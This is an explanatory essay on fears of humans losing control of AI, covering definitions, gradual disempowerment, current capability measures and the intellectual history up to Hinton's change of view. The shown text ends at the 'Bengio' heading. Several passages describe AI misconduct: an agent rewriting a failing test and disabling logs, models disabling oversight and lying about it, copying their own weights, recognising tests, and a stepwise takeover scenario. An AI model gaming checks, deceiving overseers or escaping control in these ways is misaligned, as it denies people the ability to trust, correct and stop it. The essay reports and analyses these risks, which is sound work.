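# Alarm about artificial intelligence and the fear of losing human control

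## What does losing control of AI mean?

Loss of control of artificial intelligence (AI) means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot easily regain control. The worry dates back to the founders of computing and has recently entered law. California's Senate Bill 53 lists loss of control among the incidents that leading AI developers should report, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats it as a systemic risk. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which notes both measures, finds that neither AI researchers nor older safety-critical industries have a shared definition clear enough to act on. As a result, people who disagree about whether control is slipping often mean different things by it. They may also be arguing about a feeling, which may not match how much control people actually have.

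### The vocabulary

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The models that qualify change quickly. In January 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the best result on one demanding set of software tasks, and by early March its successor had more than doubled that result, as Cotra reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). By late November, the blogger Zvi, in *AI #196*, was trying to catch up with still newer releases, including OpenAI's Astra 6.2 and Google's Gemini Neon.

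An AI agent is a system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. If a user describes a bug to a chatbot, it will suggest a fix, but an agent with access to the code can search the files, edit them, run the tests and submit the fix.

Superintelligence would be an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. A chess program that beats every grandmaster doesn't qualify, because it can only play chess. A superintelligence would also outdo the best chemists and lawyers in their own fields. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) mention in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* that some people reserve the term for a system that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity.

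Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis with contributions from over 100 experts, describes a small alignment failure. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. Its behaviour looked right until they moved the coin, when the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

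Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same. For example, a model writes some of the training code for its successor, which then writes more and better code for the next model. Some definitions are broader than others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) applies the term to any process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI. Something of that kind is probably under way, based on an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at nearly twice their earlier pace, mostly through the use of AI. Amadori and colleagues describe a much stronger version, in which AI does most or all of the research and human expertise no longer limits the pace. An intelligence explosion is the very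 rapid rise in capability that might follow.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe loss of humanity's power over its future. An asteroid large enough to kill everyone is the simplest example. A war that killed millions would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild. But a world in which everyone lived comfortably would be one if no human could ever again change how it was run. People who work on AI often ask one another for their p(doom), the probability they assign to AI causing an existential catastrophe. These numbers are hard to compare, because one person may mean extinction within thirty years and another any permanent loss of power at any date.

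### Control over what?

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that even people who write about loss of control at length seldom establish what control is. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Their example is a farmer who controls his fields well enough to bring in a great harvest but goes hungry because he cannot cook. People can likewise control an AI without getting what they want, which is a reason to distinguish three senses of "control".

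Control over the system means that developers and operators can make an AI system do what they intend and can stop it. Control over development means that a society can decide which companies build AI systems, which systems they build, and how fast. Control over one's own life means that a person can shape her work, choices and future as AI spreads.

Suppose a programmer at a payroll company tells an AI agent to fix the code so that a failing test passes, and the agent rewrites the test instead. Researchers call this reward hacking, a shortcut that scores well without doing the job, and Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at it. If she reads the change and rejects it, she still has control over the system. But suppose the company had also let the agent release code to customers and manage the servers, and the agent had switched off the log she would have checked. She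 might not learn of the problem for weeks. The model is the same in both cases, but in the second it has more access and broader permissions. Bengio and colleagues list these, along with how critical the surrounding systems are, among the factors that determine how much harm a failure can do, and the company chose all three.

The programmer's employer may not have been keen on agents, but its competitors use them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies which insist on strict human oversight will lose to companies which give it up. Her government could be in much the same position if slowing its own developers would only give another country's developers the lead. Nobody controls the pace in this situation, even though no machine has disobeyed anyone. Chin and colleagues point out that control is always relative to who has it and at what level.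 The head of an AI company may have a great deal of control over the company's next model but almost none over whether a rival releases one first, and the programmer has no control over either.

Some writers whom Chin and colleagues cite object that humans never had control and so cannot lose it. This seems wrong for most computer programs, which an operator can switch off. The objection is stronger for control over a technology's development, but states do license drugs and nuclear reactors, so societies evidently have some power over some technologies.

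Now suppose the agents work flawlessly. The payroll company finds it needs four programmers instead of ten, and she is one of the six who lose their jobs. She has less control over her own life even though the system is under perfect control. Her risk of losing her job depends partly on her age. Bengio and colleagues cite research from the United States and Denmark that found no link between an occupation's exposure to AI and its overall employment. They also cite several studies in which, from late 2022, employment in the most exposed occupations fell for early-career workers but held steady or grew for their older colleagues. An unreliable agent might even protect her job, because somebody would have to check its work. Progress in alignment that would relieve a safety researcher could therefore make her prospects worse.

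The definition Chin and colleagues propose covers all of these losses. They accept that, by this definition, loss of control has existed for a long time and doesn't require anything close to superintelligence. This fits the way people talk about their lives. But it also makes a redundancy and a machine takeover the same kind of event at different scales, so anyone planning for emergencies will want a narrower term.

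### Sudden takeover and gradual disempowerment

Bengio and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for cases where nobody controls one or more general-purpose systems any longer and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". The January 2025 edition of their report said "no clear path to regaining control". The new wording distinguishes a disaster people can recover from and one that is permanent. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its entire emergency response scheme on that distinction, and adds that even a permanent loss of control need not mean extinction.

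The European code uses a broader definition. In the passage that *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, the risk comes from humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which could happen at a single company and last only an afternoon. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) is broader still, noting that a chatbot which gets around one of its guardrails is technically a loss of control event. On that view control comes in degrees, whereas earlier writers on AI safety tended to treat it as all or nothing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* accordingly grades its warnings, up to a level 5 at which corrective measures no longer work. People who claim that loss of control has already happened may have any of these definitions in mind.

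In a sudden takeover, a misaligned system behaves well while people are testing it and can still correct it. It gains access to money, computers or other machines, then disables the monitoring, copies itself beyond its operators' reach and blocks attempts to stop it. According to Bengio and colleagues, this can happen only if the system has the necessary capabilities and a propensity to use them this way, and people have deployed it where it has the opportunity. Researchers have seen parts of this sequence in laboratory tests. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. In at least one study, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) to new servers. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that no current system could combine such abilities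 over long periods in the real world. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control gradually, without any AI rebelling, a process they call gradual disempowerment. In their account, economies and states serve people reasonably well because they depend on people. Someone in a rich country can buy coffee because somebody pays her for useful work. Governments depend on taxes from their citizens' labour, which gives them a reason to listen to those citizens. If AI does the work more cheaply, wages stop being households' main source of income, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to respond to its voters. These losses reinforce one another, since companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of that profit on influencing policy and public opinion. At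 each step, a manager or minister makes a choice that looks sensible locally. Kulveit and colleagues hold that aligning individual AI systems would not be enough, because all this could happen even if every system did what its owner intended.

Bengio and colleagues make a similar distinction between active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, and passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for too many important decisions. The match is only rough, because a hostile system could also act slowly. Their chapter on loss of control covers the active kind, and they discuss parts of the passive kind under human autonomy, so a reader who knows only their headline definition may miss the slow route.

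*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of a gradual loss of control for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption while humans lose power. That assumption does need an argument, because chip factories and data centres depend on working institutions, and a society whose institutions were decaying might fail to keep them running. But Kulveit and colleagues describe institutions that could remain very efficient while ceasing to serve people, and that kind of decay might not slow the factories at all.

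### Losing control and feeling its loss

Perceived loss of control is a person's belief that AI cannot be steered, whether or not the belief is true. Psychologists study such beliefs with questionnaires, while an engineer would assess actual control by examining logs and permissions. The belief and an actual loss of control can each occur without the other, so there are four possible combinations.

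People may have lost control and feel that they have. The extreme case would be a hostile AI system that nobody could switch off. An everyday case is a programmer laid off because of AI, who has lost control at least over her own life.

People may lose control of AI without noticing. Kulveit and colleagues think this is quite possible if the loss is gradual. In what they call relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth and the economy booms while humans lose influence over it, and the prosperity hides the change. People can also fail to notice that they have lost control of a single system. According to Bengio and colleagues, models now regularly identify test questions as tests, so a reassuring result may show only how a model behaves when tested.

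People may also feel that they have lost control of AI when they have not. An early version of one leading chatbot produced a message telling a user it could blackmail, hack and "ruin" him. Such a message might alarm anyone, and Bengio and colleagues class it as misalignment because nobody intended such output. But they distinguish such misbehaviour from loss of control, which would require a system able to defeat the people trying to correct it.

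People may have kept control and feel calm, like a programmer who reads every change before it reaches a customer. But a programmer whose AI agent has switched off the log can feel just as calm. By themselves, calm and alarm are weak evidence of whether people still have control, though either counts for more in someone who has seen the logs. A person can also be right about one kind of control and wrong about another. For example, someone who fears for her job may be right that she has little control over whether she keeps it, but wrong that the machines are out of control.

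### How capable are the systems in late 2026?

METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes about half the time. Cotra, who works there, gave a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released only two and a half months later. In January 2026 she had guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought her forecasts for software were much too cautious. OpenAI estimated that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. On 20 November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which said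 that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. For the update, METR asked models to design new evaluations, but its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress has been fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and slower on work that calls for judgement.

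These figures are less certain than they look. METR has few very long tasks, and the 95% confidence interval around its twelve-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that a jump from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. This makes the earlier growth less impressive, but it has less bearing on models that have already passed 30 minutes. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that real work is messier than any benchmark, that agents manage far shorter tasks in it, and that the gap between forecast and reality is widening. He makes a good case that agents are less capable at real work than benchmarks suggest, and against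 forecasts that put superintelligence very close. The same kind of evidence is less reassuring about the speed of progress. When a success rate doubles between March and October, a company has little time to learn what its agents will do before it is running different ones.

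## When did scientists first fear that machines would take control?

Scientists first voiced this fear almost as soon as they had working computers. Around 1951, Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, told a radio audience that people should expect machines to take control. Nine years later, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines might act too fast for anyone to correct them. Both men credited the fear to the English writer Samuel Butler, who had written about it in 1863.

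### Butler and Čapek

Butler was farming sheep in New Zealand when he read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. On 13 June 1863 a Christchurch newspaper, The Press, printed a letter from him under the pseudonym Cellarius, as *Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts. In the letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, Butler traced the descent of machines from the lever and the pulley, as a naturalist would trace the descent of animals. He asked what would succeed humans as the ruling creature, and thought people were building their own successors. In his account, people improve machines because better ones are useful, and spend more and more of their lives tending them, so machines can gain control without any plan or malice. Butler expected this to take ages, but he recommended destroying every machine at once, and added that if this was already impossible, human servitude had already begun.

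Samuel Butler developed the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). According to *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), a history of such fears, the novel describes machines as parasites that benefit from people's unwitting help, and suggests that humans might grow physically weaker under the machines' care. Butler also thought that servitude might be comfortable, at least while the machines still needed people to maintain and reproduce them. Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment depends on much the same condition, but applies it to economies and states rather than steam engines.

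It's hard to know how seriously Butler meant any of this. According to Osborne's *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise of machines over man*, Darwin took offence, but Butler later denied that he had been mocking Darwin's theory.

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. In the play, a company sells artificial workers so cheaply that factories everywhere buy them, and governments arm them. People no longer have to work, and they stop having children. A scientist at the company makes the robots more like humans, and they revolt and kill everyone except one builder. Unlike Butler's machines, Čapek's acquire a will of their own, and by then people depend on them too heavily to resist. When George Bernard Shaw and G. K. Chesterton discussed the play in London in 1923, Čapek replied that he had been more interested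 in the people than in the robots. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, nevertheless credits Butler and Čapek with recognizing the danger before any computer scientist did.

### Turing's lecture

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing challenged the common view that a machine cannot think for you. He believed that a machine could learn from experience. If people built one, he wrote, the machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and "at some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control" (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline of early arguments). He expected them to pull ahead because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He didn't explain what the machines would want or how being cleverer would give them power, and later writers had to supply both steps.

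Turing delivered the lecture on a BBC discussion programme made in Manchester. The regular panel included the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Michael Polanyi, according to the introductory note to *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory (c.1951)*. He expected opposition mainly from intellectuals afraid for their jobs. The lecture appeared in print only after his death, so his colleagues had little chance to respond to it.

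In another 1951 talk, quoted by Wilks (2019) in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Turing considered whether people could keep control by turning off the power at strategic moments. Even if that worked, he said, they would "as a species, feel greatly humbled". He considered the danger remote, but not astronomically so.

### Wiener and Samuel

Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He first feared that people would misuse the machines. *The history of digital ethics* (2025) reprints a 1950 passage in which he called the machines "helpless by themselves" but warned that a few people might use them to control everyone else. In 1949 he had also drafted an article for the New York Times, which the editor turned down. In it he warned that machines would do what people asked for and not what they should have asked for, according to Pessimists Archive,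 a blog about past alarms over technology.

By December 1959, when he lectured to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Wiener thought that machines could be dangerous even if no tyrant was using them. *Science* published a version of the lecture the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). In it, Wiener first rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. His evidence was a checkers program at IBM that used the record of past games to adjust the weight it gave to factors such as the number of pieces and their mobility. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that such machines already escaped "the completely effective control of the man who has made them".

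Wiener granted that people might eventually understand anything a machine did, but their criticism might come long after it could have helped, just as a driver who reacts too slowly may hit the wall before he can stop the car. An off switch doesn't solve this, because somebody has to know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand because his body doesn't tell him what position he is in. A bottle factory set to maximize production might bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned he should have stopped it six months earlier.

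Wiener also argued that a machine may pursue the purpose people stated and not the one they meant. In W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, a man wishes for £200 and receives it as consolation after factory machinery kills his son. Wiener feared a similar result in war. Nobody could train a machine on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules of the game misstated what the country wanted, the machine might win on points but sacrifice national survival. When people cannot intervene in time, he wrote, they must be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

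Each of these two arguments depends on the other, because a badly stated purpose does limited harm if someone can correct it in time, and a fast machine with the right purpose needs little correction.

Wiener's third consideration was slavery. An owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman masters. Some of his friends expected machines to play master-level chess in 10 to 25 years, but he made no forecast himself, and he thought the brain would remain superior at some level for a long time.

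Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who had written the checkers program, published a refutation in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces its central passage. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that unless it malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones it derives from those by following the programmer's rules. Anyone who believes otherwise, he wrote, must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as the machine.

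Samuel explained his views more fully in Burck's (1964) Fortune magazine article, *Will the computer outwit man?* He thought the program beat him through memory, accuracy and speed, without using anything a person couldn't know. He expected machines to modify their own rules and even design more powerful machines, but only after people had shown them how, which would require people to understand still more. He concluded that man would necessarily stay on top.

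Samuel was right that nothing magical happens inside a computer, and this is a fair reply to the comparison with slaves, which suggests a machine with wishes of its own. It is a weak reply to the rest of the argument, because the bottle factory has no wishes and still ruins its owner by doing exactly what he asked. Samuel also conceded a good deal by allowing for "subsidiary intentions," because a programmer can supply a goal and the rules for deriving smaller goals without foreseeing which smaller goals will result. The agent that rewrote the payroll programmer's failing test had derived one of these unforeseen goals.

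Samuel's confidence rested on the assumption that programmers would keep writing the rules. He acknowledged one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain. Researchers were already building simple devices, such as Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, whose connections grew stronger with each success. Such techniques might in theory produce a machine that acted independently of people, but Samuel thought a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Today's frontier models descend from the Perceptron, and their developers don't write the rules they follow, so Samuel's main reason for confidence no longer holds. That doesn't mean the models act independently, and they are far from copies of the brain.

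Samuel and Wiener both held to their views. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In draft comments on Wiener's work, Samuel (1981) complained of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. He thought Wiener's fears were largely unjustified and regretted that Wiener hadn't lived to see this. Wiener, who died in 1964, had told an interviewer in U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* that machines might get the upper hand, and that the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness".

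David L. Johnson of the University of Washington and the psychologist Arthur Kobler shared that worry about laziness, arguing in *Science* that a computer's neat, consistent judgments would tempt people to stop making their own. Burck, who summarized their article, thought competition would prevent this, because a company that left its decisions to a machine would lose to smarter rivals. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to have the opposite effect. Which effect it has presumably depends on whose judgment is better, and in 1964 the manager's plainly was. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that researchers have since paid less attention to this danger than to machines that undermine control on their own initiative.

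Burck's article also shows that the people who expected thinking machines soonest were enthusiastic about them rather than afraid. Herbert Simon had forecast in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and he stood by it. Marvin Minsky of MIT expected computers to be smarter than people in many ways within thirty years.

### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a British statistician, had worked with Turing on breaking German codes. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, causing an "explosion" that might end in utopia or in human extermination. The outcome would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. Good (1966) put the argument in its best-known form, in an essay that most writers date to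 1965:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

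The third step is weaker than it looks, because a machine that designs better than any person can will improve on human designs but might not be able to improve on itself. The fourth step also assumes that machines get better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements get harder to find. If the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of redesigns will fit within two years. If each takes twice as long as the one before, ten will take 1,023 years. We can't tell from Good's definition which case is closer to the truth, so "unquestionably" is too strong.

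The condition in the fifth step is the most important part for anyone worried about control, yet people often leave it out, as Gizmodo pointed out. *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) and *Scientists in silico?* (2017) both stop quoting Good just before it, which makes the passage read as a promise. The condition makes Good's plan look circular, since people would have to ask the machine how to control it and trust the answer, and a machine that was not docile could give them bad advice. Presumably his earlier remark about giving machines the right aim matters so much because somebody would have to do that before asking.

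Good was nonetheless eager to see the machine built. He opens his essay by claiming that human survival depends on building one early, and he thought it more likely than not that it would be built in the twentieth century. By 1998 he had changed his mind. In an autobiographical note he suggested replacing "survival" with "extinction", because he thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

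Sceptics have answered Good in different ways. *Scientists in silico?* suggests that perhaps the best argument that nobody will build such a machine is Bertram Bowden's quip that it is easier to make human brains "by the usual method". But nobody can copy a trained human brain overnight or run it faster, so a machine could be worth building even if it were no cleverer than a person. *Data Science at the Singularity* finds Good's wording charismatic but explains recent progress more prosaically, by how easily researchers now share data and code and build on one another's results. This may well explain much of the progress up to 2023, but it doesn't tell us what would happen once machines did the research.

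### From the singularity to *Superintelligence*

In 1958 the mathematician Stanisław Ulam recalled a conversation with his colleague John von Neumann about how accelerating technology seemed to be approaching an "essential singularity" beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, made the term popular. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, he combined it with Good's intelligence explosion and predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Shortly afterwards, he wrote, "the human era will be ended" (quoted in History of Information, *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"*).

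Vinge expected people to lose control at an earlier stage than Wiener had. He argued that human competitiveness made the singularity inevitable, so people would lose control over development before any machine escaped its operator. He thought they could still influence the initial conditions, because small things can start even the largest avalanche. The fullest early debate took place on a mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology, where Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) spent two weeks discussing questions such as whether people could understand posthuman minds. Vinge took part, but few AI researchers paid attention to the debate.

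In April 2000, Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in Wired magazine. He feared that engineered organisms, tiny machines and intelligent robots, unlike bombs, might copy themselves beyond anyone's control. He expected computers by 2030 to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of his day, which he thought might be enough for intelligent robots. He proposed that researchers give up the most dangerous lines of work. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid replied that he had predicted how technology would develop but left out how society would respond to it.

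AI researchers as a profession took up the question in 2008, when Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel of leading researchers on the long-term future of AI. The panel met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. Its members were mostly sceptical of an intelligence explosion and of any large-scale loss of control, but they recommended more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, which would have addressed part of Wiener's complaint.

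The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom then brought the argument to a wide public with *Superintelligence* (2014), which supplied the steps that Turing had left out. Bostrom argued that high intelligence can serve almost any goal, so a very capable machine need not share human values. Whatever its goal, it would have reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, because both would help it succeed. While still weak, it might behave well to avoid correction. In his best-known example, a machine with the goal of making paperclips turns the whole world into paperclips, much as Wiener's factory buried its owner in bottles. The argument does not require machines to have a will, which Samuel denied they had, but it does require a machine that pursues one goal consistently over a long time, and nobody had yet built one.

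The response was divided. According to *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017), Elon Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat", and Bill Gates expected the concern to become serious a few decades after machines had taken over many jobs. The paper also cites an account of why many AI practitioners didn't worry, and treats the problem as improbable but extremely high-stakes. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared such fears to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

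The sceptics could point to a poor record of forecasts. Butler spoke of ages and Turing of a remote danger, but from the 1960s on the expected date was usually a few decades away. Good's deadline passed in 2000, and Vinge's thirty years ran out in 2023. Bostrom cited surveys in which the median expert gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040. This record is a good reason to distrust any predicted date. It has less bearing on how humans might lose control, since Wiener's argument about speed and purpose doesn't depend on when machines become capable enough for it to matter.

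By then the argument was also reaching people who built AI systems. Wiener and Good were mathematicians outside the field, while Samuel, Simon and Minsky, who wrote the programs, had been unafraid. Open letters on the subject began to appear in 2015. In 2016 Dario Amodei, who would later head Anthropic, and colleagues at Google, OpenAI and two universities published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper, which didn't discuss machines taking over, included the example of a cleaning robot that earns a reward whenever it sees no mess, and so learns to switch off its camera.

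## Why did some leading researchers change from calm to fear?

Douglas Hofstadter, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio became afraid mainly because machines began to do things the three had expected to take decades or centuries. All three said so publicly in 2023. They already knew the argument that machines might take control, but had set it aside because such machines seemed distant. Hofstadter is a cognitive scientist whose book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) drew some of today's researchers into AI. Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, for their work on neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strength of the connections between many simple units. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with them, saw the same evidence but was not alarmed.

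### Hofstadter

Hofstadter never doubted that a machine could think. He held that a brain is physical matter, which a computer could in principle simulate, but he expected the work to take hundreds of years. The computers he had known around 1960 were so rigid that one typing error could ruin a program. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he guessed that no program would beat everyone at chess unless it had general intelligence. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion.

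A music program called EMI, which composed pieces in the style of Chopin, frightened Hofstadter more. At the Eastman School of Music, he had a pianist play one of its pieces alongside a little-known mazurka by Chopin, and many of the music faculty took EMI's piece for the real one.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who wrote her doctoral thesis under Hofstadter, opens *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019) with a meeting at Google in May 2014, where Hofstadter told about 20 engineers that their work terrified him. The engineers were puzzled. Several expected human-level AI within thirty years and saw nothing frightening in it. Mitchell concluded that Hofstadter was afraid creativity and emotion would turn out to be easy to produce, not that machines would become too clever or malicious. If a small chip could trivialize a mind like Chopin's, he told her, "it would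 destroy my sense of what humanity is about". Her reading fits most of what he said, but he also said he didn't want machines to leave his children in the dust, which is a worry about being overtaken, however the machines work.

In 2014 Hofstadter still doubted that machines would overtake people soon, but by the summer of 2023 he had lost that comfort. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"* (2023) reported a podcast interview in which he listed the achievements that had shaken his beliefs, from chess and Go to translation and poetry. Language models also surprised him because he had never thought that deep thinking could come out of a feed-forward network, where signals pass through the layers in only one direction. He may have been more surprised than he needed to be, since a chatbot takes in each word it has written before it produces the next,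 which gives it a kind of loop. Part of him thought machines would overtake people in five years, part of him thought twenty, and part of him had no idea.

He thought AI might kill everyone, or might leave people alive but insignificant, beside something they could understand no better than cockroaches understand humans. He said he thought about this every day, and that it depressed him in a way he hadn't felt for a very long time. Systems that knew so much more and worked so much faster made him feel diminished and "like a very imperfect, flawed structure". It almost seemed right to him that creatures as forgetful and inconsistent as humans should be eclipsed.

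At about the same time, he published an essay in The Atlantic that sounded sceptical of AI. GPT-4 had written an account, in his voice, of why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and he called it a travesty. According to The Decoder, he was baffled that insightful friends would let "opaque computational systems" do their intellectual work, and he feared that widespread trust in them would undermine truth itself. The essay is largely consistent with the interview, where he also said that current models made too many mistakes to count as more intelligent than people. He despaired at the pace of improvement, and a bad answer from GPT-4 is weak evidence about that pace.

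### Hinton

Hinton spent fifty years working on neural networks, largely because he hoped to learn how the brain works. He told Lazarus (2023) in *The godfather of AI* that for 49 of those years he believed brains were better than anything he and his colleagues were building. He had worried about particular uses of AI, such as autonomous weapons, but had ignored the possibility that it might wipe out humanity.

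For years Hinton had also told people that it would be a long time before a machine could explain why a joke was funny. Then PaLM, a language model at Google, where he worked, explained one. Allyn (2023), in *The godfather of AI warns of AI possibly outperforming humans*, reports that Hinton had thought AI with greater general intelligence than a person was 30 to 50 years away, and now thought it might be only five.

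Explaining one joke is weak evidence, especially if PaLM did so without understanding it, and linguists who follow Noam Chomsky deny that such models understand anything. Hinton disagrees. In *Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), a telephone interview from the night he learned of his Nobel Prize in Physics, he said he hoped the prize would make people believe him on this point. He also had an argument that doesn't depend on any one conversation with a chatbot. Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke* describes a further turning point, when he realized that neural networks are much better than people at sharing what they have learned.

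The argument starts from the fact that engineers build digital computers so that the same program does exactly the same thing on any of them. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, contrasts them with analog computers that, like brains, would exploit the quirks of their own physical parts. Such machines could run on very little power, according to CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), the announcement of a talk he gave in Cambridge that May. But Hinton calls this kind of computation mortal, because whatever a machine learned would suit only its own parts and would be lost when it broke down.

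Digital networks are not mortal in this sense, and they can learn together:

1. Engineers make many copies of a network, with identical weights, and run them on separate computers.
2. Each copy processes different data and works out how those data should change each weight.
3. The computers average these changes and apply the average to every copy.
4. The copies are identical again, and each has now learned from all the data.

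Suppose one weight is 0.50. One copy's data would raise it by 0.04, and the other's would raise it by 0.02. Both copies raise it by the average, 0.03, to 0.53, and they update every other weight the same way.

People can't do this, because the connection strengths in one person's brain suit that person's neurons and would be useless in another brain. A teacher has to produce sentences, and the pupil adjusts her own connections until she can produce similar ones. Bengio, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, puts the rate of spoken language at 39 bits per second. At that rate, conveying the weights of a network with 100 billion connections, at 16 bits each, would take about 1,300 years of nonstop talking. A fast link between two computers could carry them in minutes. To illustrate the advantage, Hinton describes a doctor who has seen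 100 million patients, including dozens with a condition that most doctors never see.

Companies do train large models in much this way, but Hinton exaggerated when he told Lazarus that when one agent learns something, all the others instantly know it. The chatbots of 2023 ran on fixed weights, so anything that came up in one conversation stayed there unless the company used it in further training. The argument is also about how much a system could know, and a system that knew everything might still have no tendency to seize control.

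For that step, Hinton argued, much as Bostrom had, that gaining more control helps with almost any goal. He told Lazarus to think of a baby in a highchair who keeps dropping his spoon so that his mother will pick it up. He also worried about evolution among machines. If several very capable systems began to copy themselves, the one that copied itself best would displace the others, and being kind to humans might not help it spread. This would require systems that could reproduce without anyone's permission, and Hinton presented it as a possibility rather than a forecast.

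He said that he had been unable to sleep for months. AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* repeats his statement to the New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work. That same week he told Lazarus that he didn't really have regrets, because when he chose the work its benefits looked certain and its risks remote. Both may be true, since a person can be sorry about how a decision turned out and still think it was reasonable. He also had several reasons for leaving Google. Fortune (2023) reported that he resigned specifically to share his concerns. To Lazarus he mentioned his age and his wish to speak without censoring himself, and said his praise of Google would be more credible if he no longer worked there.

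### Bengio

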